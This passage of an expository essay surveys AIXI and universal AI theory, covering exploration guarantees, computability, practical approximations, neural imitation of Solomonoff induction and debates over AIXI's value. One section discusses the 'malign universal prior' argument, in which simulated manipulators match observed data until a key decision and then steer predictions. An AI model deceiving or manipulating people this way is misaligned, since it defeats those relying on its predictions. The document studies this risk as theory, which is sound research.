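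With the dogmatic prior, this agent would usually draw the hell environment and press left. But sooner or later it would draw a hypothesis that recommends the right button, press it, and find out what it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the general principle that an agent that explores enough takes every action from time to time, so it learns about all of its options by learning about its own behaviour.

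The proof makes this precise. The true environment μ never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps following μ's best policy now and then. The same is true of every other hypothesis that survives. Since Bayesian predictions become accurate for whatever an agent actually does, the surviving hypotheses must come to agree about the results of one another's best policies. If the agent has drawn a surviving hypothesis ρ, then

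$$
V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*} \;\approx\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*} \;\approx\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}
$$

where π* with a subscript is the best policy for that environment. The left-hand side is the best value possible in the true world, and the right-hand side is what the agent gets there by acting on ρ. The inequality in the middle holds because no policy beats ρ's own best policy in ρ. Acting on a wrong hypothesis is therefore eventually almost as good as acting on the right one.

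*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a guarantee for AIQI, which predicts its rewards without a model of the world. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted total reward over a fixed number of future steps, and occasionally picks an action at random. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the last, one step in a thousand is random, and the other parameters are set suitably, the gap will eventually stay below 0.1 with probability one. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee a gap below one quarter in this sense.

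Like Self-AIXI, AIQI needs hypotheses that cover its own behaviour, which a reflective oracle can provide. AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from someone else's history. If it studies a weak chess player's games, it learns how well each move turns out when a weak player makes the moves that follow, so a good sacrifice will look like a blunder. AIXI would use the same games to learn the rules and the opponent's habits, and could then plan its own continuation.

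All these guarantees have a serious weakness: they compare the agent with the best it can still do. Suppose one button leads to a room with no exit and no rewards. An agent that presses it meets the standard at once, since no agent could do better from inside the room. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to explore even when it knows that the actions involved are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A stricter standard is regret, which measures how much less reward an agent collects than one that knew the true environment from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero, but only if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. They also doubt that anyone can say how fast such general agents will learn.

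So neither kind of agent is clearly better. AIXI may miss a fortune because it wrongly believes that looking for it would be fatal, while an agent with an objective guarantee may look for it and die. Wyeth and Hutter say that such guarantees are hard to prove for universal agents, because these agents cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions about their environments.

### Can anyone use a universal prior?

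The guarantee for prediction holds for any reference machine, but predictions from little data still depend on which machine is chosen. In a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, for example, every emerald examined so far has been green. Each has also been "grue", which means either green and already examined or blue and not yet examined. On a reference machine that treats "grue" as a basic word, the shorter program predicts that the next emerald will be blue.

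Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more, so a prior over infinitely many programs must give tiny weights to nearly all the long ones. But this would still be true if someone shuffled the weights of the first billion programs, so it gives no reason to prefer green to grue.

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering, because any two such priors almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate. Sterkenburg, following Putnam, objected that nobody can compute such a prior. Defenders reply that a program can approximate it.

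Each reply is reasonable, but together they leave a defender with a dilemma, because nobody can use the universal prior itself and evidence may never remove the bias of a usable approximation. By Putnam's argument, any computable predictor assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, so they may never agree. Each may even have to assign some probability to the same evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would mean assuming from the start that the world does not follow certain computable patterns, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid.

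A defender might answer that the approximations are only estimates of the true prior, so it doesn't matter whether they agree with each other. This works if an agent can have a prior that it can't compute, but it is hard to see what that would mean for a physical machine, whose behaviour depends on the calculations it performs. The dilemma is less of an added problem for AIXI, because two AIXIs with different reference machines may act differently forever even if both compute their priors exactly.

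### Manipulators inside the prior

A different worry is that the universal prior might favour hypotheses that contain manipulative reasoners. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces this worry to a 2016 blog post in which Paul Christiano argued that the prior may be "malign".

As in the diamond problem, a short program may simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves, and the program's long running time does not reduce its weight. The simulated beings may realise that people in other universes make predictions with the universal prior. If they care about those universes, they can try to influence the predictions. They would output data that match what those people have observed, up to the moment of an important decision, and then output whatever data serve their own aims. Their program would fit all the evidence until then, and might have a large share of the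 weight.

Wyeth at first rejected this argument because the reasoning based on the prior seemed correct. If we really are likely to be in a simulation, Wyeth thought, we should take that possibility seriously. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* explains why Wyeth now finds the argument more plausible. It uses the name Predictoria for the universe where people use the prior, and Adversaria for the universe whose inhabitants try to influence them.

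A hypothesis about Predictoria has to specify its laws, its starting conditions and where the data come from. A hypothesis about a simulation inside Adversaria has to specify the same three things for Adversaria, but it need not describe the simulators, because they evolve by themselves. Wei Dai, a commenter, argued that the two descriptions could be about equally long. If Adversaria ran a trillion simulations of Predictoria, the simulations would together far outweigh the original.

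A point about location changed Wyeth's mind. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior does not assume this. It includes the possibility that the data come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a direct description needs extra bits to specify that the data reach a computer on an inhabited planet. Adversaria would simulate only places where someone makes important decisions, so its hypothesis needs almost no extra bits for most of that information. If, for example, the information takes 60 bits in the direct description and Adversaria adds only 50, the manipulators' hypothesis starts with about a thousand times the weight of the direct one.

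The argument still requires many conditions to hold. The manipulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power to spare. They must care about universes they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with rival manipulators. People in Predictoria must also be able to work out roughly what the manipulators want, or the threat won't affect their decisions. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, although Wyeth expects this evidence to accumulate slowly.

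Solomonoff's error bound limits the total error such a hypothesis can cause, but not when that error occurs, so the manipulators could save their one false prediction for the decision that matters most.

There is also no obvious repair. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that does expect to be running on a computer somewhere. Aliens could then build many copies of that predictor, give them the same data as ours, and follow the data with a manipulative message. If most of the predictors that see these data belong to aliens, ours should expect the message. Penalising slow programs might not help, because a program could reason briefly about what the aliens would do instead of simulating them. One commenter doubted this, arguing that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would send.

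The problem may not depend on the universal prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the part about Solomonoff induction can be replaced with a more general argument. Wyeth no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in Christiano's reasoning, but still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. Any robot we could build would have to approximate the prior, and the argument may or may not apply to the approximation.

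## What is lost when the agent has to run on a real computer?

A real computer can hold only finitely many hypotheses, so an agent that runs on one may lack the hypothesis it needs. In the earlier example of a scientific revolution, the new theory's program was 30 bits longer than the old one's. Suppose the old theory takes 90 bits and the new one 120, and the agent has room only for programs of up to 100 bits. AIXI would change theories after about ten experiments. If no other program within the limit does better than the old theory, the limited agent will keep giving every outcome a probability of 10%, and it will lose about 3 bits more than the new theory in every experiment, however many there are.

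The agent's poor record is evidence that its hypothesis class contains no good model, but Bayes' rule can't supply a better one. Someone has to raise the limit or add the missing theory, which means the agent has to revise its world-model after all.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Even a program with unlimited time cannot compute all of AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* sorts versions of the agent by how closely an ordinary program can approach them. It holds that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if it is at least limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of it that eventually settle. One can then stop the program at any time and use its latest answer.

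| What we want to know | What an ordinary program can provide |
|---|---|
| A near-best action in a known, computable environment | The answer |
| The universal prior's probability for a whole sequence | Estimates that rise towards the answer |
| The universal prior's probability for the next symbol | Estimates that may rise or fall but eventually settle |
| A near-best action for AIXI | Estimates that eventually settle |
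| AIXI's exact action | Estimates that may never settle |

Accepting near-best actions avoids the problem of exact ties, but an agent with an infinite horizon faces another obstacle. Hutter's original formula counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, and no program can work out, even in the limit, which hypotheses will produce percepts forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* removes this obstacle with a formula that counts each reward when it arrives, even if the percepts later stop.

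Agents that explore more have similar difficulties. BayesExp relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit computable, but Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable agent with a guarantee similar to BayesExp's in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

None of these results gives us a usable program, because no program can calculate how long to wait for the estimates to settle. AIXI's near-best actions are uncomputable, and such a program would let us compute them.

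### Searching every short program

Hutter's AIXItl does finish its calculations, because it limits programs to *l* bits and *t* steps per cycle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the algorithm in three steps:

1. Go through every possible proof up to a chosen length. Keep each program of at most *l* bits for which there is a proof that it never overestimates its own future reward, as judged by AIXI's mixture.
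2. In each cycle, run all of these programs for at most *t* steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a bad program from winning with an inflated estimate. They also exclude any good program whose reliability has no short proof.

Hutter would have liked an agent that takes *t* steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as any other agent that fast, but noted that there may be no such agent. AIXItl is much slower than the programs it considers. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives its time per cycle as proportional to *t* × 2^*l*. If *t* is a million and the computer performs 10^18 steps per second, choosing one action takes roughly this long:

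| Program length *l* | Time for one action |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 microsecond |
| 60 bits | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. Faster computers won't help much, because each extra bit doubles the work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Even if all of that growth applied to this search, it would add only about 3.3 bits to *l* each year.

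The search for proofs adds a large amount of one-off computation. To cover proofs that are 100 eight-bit characters long, AIXItl would have to check nearly 10^241 possible strings.

AIXItl can also fail because it relies on proof. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a reference machine that behaves like an ordinary one but also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it found one, its output would make every program's estimate wrong. To prove that any program is reliable, AIXItl would therefore have to prove that arithmetic contains no contradiction. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove this about itself, so AIXItl cannot verify any program to run.

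The thesis calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". Near-optimal AIXI is limit computable, so one can run a program that approximates it and stop when time runs out. As the time limit grows, the program's choices converge to near-optimal ones, which AIXItl does not guarantee.

### A class small enough to use

The first practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, left out most of AIXI's hypotheses. Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and two colleagues developed it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Its hypotheses are context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might also use the two before it if the last bit was a 0.

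There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits, and more than 2^(2^95) that look back at most 96. An algorithm called context tree weighting can still compute the exact mixture of all of them. At each point in the tree, it counts the bits that have followed that context, and gives equal weight to stopping there and to looking one bit further back, so simpler trees get more weight. A new bit affects only one point at each level, so an update for trees of depth 96 takes about 96 small calculations.

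The agent also samples possible futures instead of checking them all. In its version of the video game Pac-Man, each cycle has up to 2^26 combinations of action and percept, so a complete search four cycles ahead would cover up to 2^104 futures, or about 2 × 10^31. The agent samples 500 and uses more of them to test actions that have done well so far.

These shortcuts were enough for small games. The agent started without knowing the rules, and came close to optimal play with the following resources:

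| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Listening for a tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a three-card deck | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |

In Pac-Man, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and flee from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when that would have been safe, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

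This game shows the limits of the agent's class of hypotheses. The agent's trees used only the last 96 bits of its history, and each cycle took 26 bits, so its predictions could depend on little more than the last three and a half cycles. If it had smelled food ten cycles earlier, it could not use that information. More experience would not have changed this, because none of its hypotheses covered a longer period. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* acknowledges that the agent would do poorly in any world that short trees cannot predict, and that it could not realistically handle real-world images or sound.

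The agent also lost AIXI's built-in balance between exploring and earning reward. Judging when an experiment is worthwhile requires looking far ahead, which took too much computation, so the designers made the agent take random actions while it was learning.

### Adding models while the agent runs

Designers can enlarge a finite class by combining two mixtures into one, but they have to choose each one's weight. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a human operator add models throughout the agent's life. The operator supplies yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the observed infection rate exceeds a certain level, and the agent builds new context trees from these questions. When memory is full, a new model replaces an old one.

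This brings back the problem of new theories. Yang-Zhao and colleagues solve it by treating a new model as if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture up to that point. Its starting weight is

$$
w_{\text{new}} \;=\; e^{-L_t}
$$

where *L* with the subscript *t* is the mixture's total loss so far, measured with natural logarithms. A model present from the start has a weight of *e* to the power of minus its own total loss.

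Suppose the agent starts with ten equally weighted models. The first model it adds gets exactly 1/11 of the total weight, however long the history is. If the new model is excellent, dominance guarantees that the mixture loses at most 3.5 bits more than that model from then on. If it is useless, adding it increases the mixture's loss by at most 0.14 bits.

The next new model gets 1/12, and so on, as long as the agent removes only models that have almost no weight left. Ninety useless additions would therefore increase the mixture's loss by at most 3.3 bits in total. This avoids the problem Sterkenburg and de Heide found when every new hypothesis gets at least a tenth of the probability. Earman's complaint about shrinking shares still applies, but mildly, because the model added after those ninety would start with about 1% of the weight and could add at most 6.7 bits to the mixture's loss before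 it caught up.

Under this rule, a new model gets no credit for explaining old evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter's rule gives that credit, but it requires the agent to store its entire history.

In experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced the lowest-weighted model every 4,000 steps and made the new models more informative over time. One task was to control an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people by vaccinating or quarantining those with the most important connections. The agent did far better than two methods based on decision trees. It also adapted faster than a version in which each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced. But in a simple game of rock-paper-scissors, the frequent introduction of new models made its play unstable at first.

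Every model predicts rewards, so nobody has to translate the agent's goal when one model replaces another. Someone still has to come up with the models, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method places "a huge burden of learning" on the human expert. Their guarantee compares the agent only with the best series of models it received, so it offers little assurance if the operator never supplies a good one.

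### Training a network to imitate the mixture

A designer can also do most of the computation in advance by repeatedly picking a random program, running it, and training a neural network to predict the output without seeing the program. To minimise its average loss, the network has to predict as a Bayesian mixture of those programs would, giving more weight to the ones that fit the output so far.

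In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the output of random programs. The programs were written in a minimal language with seven instructions, and each could run for 1,000 steps and output up to 256 symbols. These limits make the training mixture computable. Raising them and training on ever more data would bring the network's predictions closer to those of the universal prior, provided that the network could represent the mixture and training could find it.

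A separate test used data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting computes the exact mixture. The largest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) both predicted as well as context tree weighting.

No exact answer was available for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, based on the lengths of the programs that had produced the data. All the networks had a loss below this limit. Larger networks did best, and the output of longer programs was harder to predict. Transformers trained on this data were also slightly more accurate on a set of algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

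These results show that networks can learn to predict like a mixture over a fairly broad class, but not that they become universal. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers' performance broke down, while the LSTMs performed better.

Later work has moved from artificial tasks to real data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, a 2025 paper, reports that a model trained first on randomly computed data later learns real data faster and generalises better. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together from scratch. One writes programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The program-writing network earns a reward when its program's output would push the other further in the direction it has recently been learning. Rewarding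 difficulty alone would not work, because random data are as hard as possible to predict and contain nothing to learn.

The predictor steadily improved at predicting text, images, speech and music as computing power increased, even though it wasn't trained on any natural data. Cowsik and colleagues did use some real text and DNA to choose the training settings. The predictor improved much more slowly when trained on programs drawn from a fixed prior like Solomonoff's. The universal prior guarantees that the right program has some weight, but when time is limited, how well a learner does also depends on which programs it sees first.

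*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, another 2025 paper, goes further and argues that training a language model is mathematically equivalent to approximating the universal prior. Its theorem shows that the probabilities it constructs never exceed Solomonoff's. This bound is weak evidence of a close match, since a predictor that gave every sequence zero probability would also satisfy it.

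*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) left open what happens to the theoretical guarantees when training is imperfect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows that even a very good approximation can fail for a long time after histories to which the mixture assigns low probability. For example, a network whose expected total loss is only 0.001 bits above the exact mixture's could still predict at random for about a million steps in a row after a history to which the mixture gave a probability of 2^−30.

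The same paper also considers a network used on a different mix of tasks from the one it was trained on, where no kind of task is more than *C* times as common in use as in training. On average, the network's total squared error then exceeds an ideal predictor's by at most an amount proportional to log *C* + *C* × η, where η is the network's excess loss on the training mix. Training on more examples of rare but important tasks therefore gives some protection.

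A network of this kind adapts to new data while its parameters stay fixed, much as AIXI shifts weight between hypotheses it already has. If its training has not prepared it for a type of pattern, it needs more training, which changes the predictor itself. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that also learns which universal prior to use, but this learner is no more computable than Solomonoff's.

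### When every hypothesis is false

If the truth is outside the class of hypotheses an agent considers, its Bayesian mixture may never settle on an answer. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time, and starts with equal weights. Each head triples the odds of the first hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses there is about a 96% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the hypotheses, and it is equally likely to be either. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails keeps returning to zero, so the agent will keep switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. It loses about 0.2 bits per toss compared with someone who knows that the coin is fair.

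Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, replaces the list of hypotheses with a market. Its original purpose was to give probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. The traders are efficient programs that buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true, and the share prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the coin example, a trader could buy shares in heads at 0.25 and sell them at 0.75, for an average profit of 0.25 per toss. The prices must therefore approach 0.5 if no efficient trader can predict the tosses. A trader doesn't need a complete theory of the world, because it can choose to bet only where it has found a pattern. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and its guarantees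 don't specify when the prices will become accurate. It also provides only probabilities, so an agent would still need a way to choose actions.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, lets hypotheses be vague. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. Under the earlier barometer rule, for example, the chance of rain is at least 70% after the barometer falls and could be anything on other days. Suppose the agent can take either a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if it rains. After the barometer falls, it takes the bet, because the bet's expected value is at least 0.7. On other days that value could be 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.6. If the rule is true and the agent can learn it without making irreversible mistakes, the agent will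 eventually do about as well as the rule's worst case allows, even if the rest of the weather is too complicated for it to model. This weakens the grain of truth condition but does not remove it, because some hypothesis in the class still has to contain the true distribution. A very vague hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees little, and planning for the worst can make the agent pass up good opportunities.

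### Why a bigger computer does not remove the problem

*The World Is Bigger!* argues that no agent can outgrow a world that also runs the agent's own computations, so an engineer can't count on building a computer large enough to hold an accurate model of everything that matters. The paper represents the world as an unlimited grid, such as the Game of Life, that can carry out any computation, and the agent as a finite patch of that grid. However large the patch is, the world has more capacity, and there are patterns of behaviour that the agent can't produce.

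AIXI always has its whole history available, but a physical agent has finite memory and eventually has to discard some of its evidence. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1,000 possible states. If each percept is one bit, there are more possible histories than states after 1,001 cycles, so the agent must treat some different histories as the same. It may later think of a hypothesis that the discarded evidence would have supported.

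*The World Is Bigger!* also studies agents that try to make their future behaviour as complex as possible while keeping it predictable from their past. The paper proves that such an agent does worse if it ever stops learning. In an experiment where agents observed only their own actions, standard deep networks failed to sustain this behaviour. Simpler networks, whose layers perform only linear operations, sustained it, and larger ones did better.

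The theorem depends on that unusual goal. An agent that earns its reward in a simple, stable part of the world might learn everything it needs and then stop learning without any loss. The limit on capacity applies to every agent in such a world, but whether an agent has to keep revising its model also depends on its goal.

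## Is AIXI a useful guide for building real AI?

Nobody proposes to build AIXI itself, so the dispute about its usefulness concerns what people can learn from a definition they can't run.

### An upper limit on intelligence

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Shane Legg, make a recent case for AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence. Superintelligence may be very different from today's systems, so extrapolating from them may be unreliable. AIXI lets researchers start instead from what the best possible agent could do. The Legg-Hutter scale extends past human intelligence to AIXI and gives the human level no special place. The theory also shows that superintelligence would have limits. For example, no predictor can learn from data more efficiently than Solomonoff's, averaged over the universal prior.

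AIXI is a learning method, so its counterpart is a language model's design and training procedure. A fair comparison with a finished model would use an AIXI that had seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. The theory guarantees AIXI an advantage only as the tests cover more and more kinds of task.

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a modern engine. Engineers built steam engines long before Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of their efficiency in 1824, and Genewein and colleagues think people may likewise build superintelligence before anyone connects the theory to the practice of deep learning.

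Engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine. An engine that takes in heat at 900 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most two thirds of the heat into work, so an engine that manages 40% has room for improvement. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score on a test in the same way. Researchers can calculate an exact limit for some small classes of hypotheses, such as context trees, but not for AIXI, which weighs every computable hypothesis.

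Genewein and colleagues list other shortcomings of AIXI. It is not in its own hypothesis class, although they think reflective versions address this. Average performance across all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. Restricting the class of worlds would require strong new assumptions. A milder remedy is to choose a reference machine that favours worlds like ours, and they suggest training on as much interesting data as possible might have a similar effect.

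### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky's argument for studying agents like AIXI starts with what Edgar Allan Poe wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess position leaves the next move open.

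In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, and it took 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what a practical program would have to approximate.

Yudkowsky calls this approach "unbounded analysis". If nobody can write a program that would solve a problem on an infinitely fast computer, then people are still confused about the problem, and better hardware won't help. He considers Hutter's definition a landmark because it was the first complete specification of a general agent, even if only for a simplified setting. It also let researchers show precisely how such an agent's goals could differ from its designers'.

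The method has its own risks. A simplification may remove the difficulty that someone wanted to study. For example, an agent that could simulate its successor exactly would have no trouble deciding whether to trust it, but the successor would have to be smaller than the agent. Another mistake is to give the difficulty a symbol without resolving it. Adding a term to AIXI's equation for "the value of everything that happens to the agent's hardware" achieves nothing until someone explains how to calculate it. And since nobody can run the program, some errors that a test would reveal may go unnoticed.

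### Why Yudkowsky is also a critic

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares argue that AIXI is the wrong thing to approximate. AIXI expects to go on choosing actions after an anvil has crushed its computer, it maximizes a reward signal instead of caring about the world, and it can't change its own program to win someone's trust. Exact AIXI has these faults, so more computing power would not remove them.

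Yudkowsky's two positions are consistent because they concern different problems. He values AIXI because it solves the problem of how to earn rewards in an unknown world, for an agent that stands outside that world and can't be altered. But designers need an agent that is part of its world, can change, and cares about what they care about. Nobody knows how to specify such an agent, even with unlimited computing power. By the standard of unbounded analysis, this means people don't yet understand the problem, and a faster approximation of AIXI would not change that.

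In the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger blamed AIXI's "unrealistic prior". People form roughly accurate beliefs about how a drug or an injury will affect their minds, but Bensinger held that AIXI could not, however much data it had. A commenter replied that small children don't understand such dangers either, and survive because their parents watch them. Bensinger agreed that good data matter too, and said it would refute the criticism if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually acquired one.

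Wyeth's modified AIXI, which can learn about damage from harmless interference, goes some way towards such a refutation.

### Turning objections into theorems

Wyeth defends AIXI as a shared framework for research. Critics of AIXI tend to state their objections informally and then develop their own new mathematics, so their results are hard to combine. Wyeth would prefer them to work like computational complexity theorists, who often prove theorems about the obstacles they meet. If AIXI fails in some situation, a proof can show which assumption is responsible and whether a small change would help.

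This approach has produced results, some of which count against AIXI. Leike and Hutter used a dogmatic prior to show how little some optimality claims guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter used a copying world to show how an agent can fail when it predicts its own actions and percepts as one sequence, and Kusum showed that a reflective oracle repairs this. Wyeth once claimed to have rebutted nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but now calls that a drastic overstatement and considers many of the criticisms roughly correct, though not formal enough.

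A theorem about AIXI may not hold for a program that approximates it. Solomonoff's error bound, for example, becomes much weaker for approximate predictors. Wyeth agrees that the original AIXI model can't describe self-improvement, and that choosing a goal for an AIXI-like agent is about as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. But Wyeth sees safe self-improvement as separate from, and less urgent than, the problem of building even a modestly superhuman agent that shares those values.

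### All the reasoning happens inside one hypothesis

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* The post began as a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, which discusses how an agent can model a world that contains it.

The objection concerns theories that start with a set of practical strategies and define an ideal rule for choosing among or averaging them. In Solomonoff's theory, the strategies are computable predictors and the rule is the universal mixture. No program can carry out this rule, so it is not itself a practical strategy.

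Suppose an engineer builds a predictor that averages a thousand models and gives simpler ones more weight. In Solomonoff's mixture, this whole predictor is one program. If averaging and favoring simplicity help, the predictor already benefits from both. The ideal theory adds only the benefit of averaging over all programs, which no real system can do.

For the same reason, nostalgebraist objects to calling a successful program an approximation of the ideal. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and gives more weight to those with better records, but the strong player isn't consulting anyone, even approximately.

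One reader replied that a full search is just as impossible in chess, but a program can play quite well by searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning. Another gave an example from computer vision, where the exact method of tracking a moving depth camera is too slow. Engineers instead assume that successive images differ mainly in simple geometric ways, and they know to check that assumption first when the system fails.

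In response, nostalgebraist pointed out that the same ideal can have many approximations, some much better than others. Two infinite series for π illustrate this:

$$
4-\frac{4}{3}+\frac{4}{5}-\cdots \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3+\frac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4}-\frac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6}+\cdots
$$

The first ten terms of the series on the left add up to about 3.042, and those of the series on the right to about 3.142. Both series approach π, so their shared limit can't explain why the second sum is closer to it. Likewise, the fact that a program approaches AIXI in the limit doesn't explain why it works well with the computing power available.

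This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect all of the theory. The dominance bound holds for any weighted average of models, including one small enough to run. For example, the total log loss of an equal mixture of a thousand models is at most about 10 bits higher than that of the best model, and engineers can rely on this without using AIXI. The objection also does little to weaken AIXI as an upper limit, since an upper limit need not describe how real systems work.

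### Rationality with limited resources

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed an alternative ideal in 1995. An agent is "bounded optimal" if no other program that its machine could run would do better:

$$
l^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{l\,\in\,L_M} V(l, M, E, U)
$$

Here *M* is the machine, *L_M* is the set of programs it can run, *E* is the class of environments and *U* is the utility function. *V* is the program's expected utility on that machine, so it accounts for how long the program takes to decide.

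Suppose each second of delay subtracts 0.5 from a program's score. A thorough program finds an action worth 10 after nine seconds, and a quick one finds an action worth 7 after one second. The quick program does better, scoring 6.5 to the thorough program's 5.5. AIXI's equation can't represent this trade-off because it assumes that thinking takes no time.

Russell and Subramanian applied the idea to a simplified mail-sorting machine. They also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

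Like Orseau and Ring's equation for an agent made of bits in its environment, this definition describes the best program without explaining how to find it. Someone also has to specify the environments the agent will face. But the best program is one that the machine can run, so this definition avoids nostalgebraist's objection.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an intelligent system has to work in real time, on a finite machine, and deal with tasks that nobody anticipated. AIXI would not be even an extreme case of intelligence in this sense, because it never has to decide what to spend its time thinking about.

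Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, argues that Solomonoff's theory leaves out uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Someone guessing the trillionth digit of π might give each possible digit a probability of 10%. After a long calculation, they would be almost certain of the answer without having observed anything new in the outside world. A standard Bayesian agent changes its beliefs only in response to observations, and it is assumed to know all the logical consequences of its hypotheses already.

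Wyeth accepts that this is probably a real gap, but thinks it is too early to say how future systems will handle their limits, and so prefers to study AIXI as the point that approximations get closer to as they improve. This makes sense if the details of those limits turn out not to matter much for very capable systems. If they do, researchers can't leave a theory of reasoning with limited resources until later.

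### What has AIXI contributed to today's AI?

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of universal AI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Legg studied under Hutter before co-founding DeepMind, but that doesn't show that AIXI's equation helped anyone design a successful model.

They attribute the recent success of AI to scale, meaning larger models, more data and more computing power. They also note that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess. Progress comes from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates that make the search more efficient. AIXI's equation is a brute-force search with none of these improvements.

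The theory may still help explain why current methods work. Research on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggests that a good predictor can do most of what an agent has to do. Training a large network on varied data might produce an increasingly universal predictor, to which designers could add planning. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to the idea that current methods can go a long way towards general intelligence. They call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

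### Does universal prediction explain pretraining?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a large amount of text. Suppose each training text comes from a randomly chosen source, such as an author or a type of puzzle, and let ξ be the weighted mixture of all the sources. The average loss of a network ρ is then

$$
L(\rho) \;=\; H(\xi) + D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)
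$$

where *H* is the entropy of the mixture, which is the loss that no predictor can avoid, and *D* is the relative entropy between the mixture and the network. Only *D* depends on the network, and it is zero only if the network predicts exactly as the mixture does. Training therefore pushes a language model towards Bayesian prediction, just as it does a network trained on random programs.

This helps explain how a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The examples are evidence about which source the text comes from.

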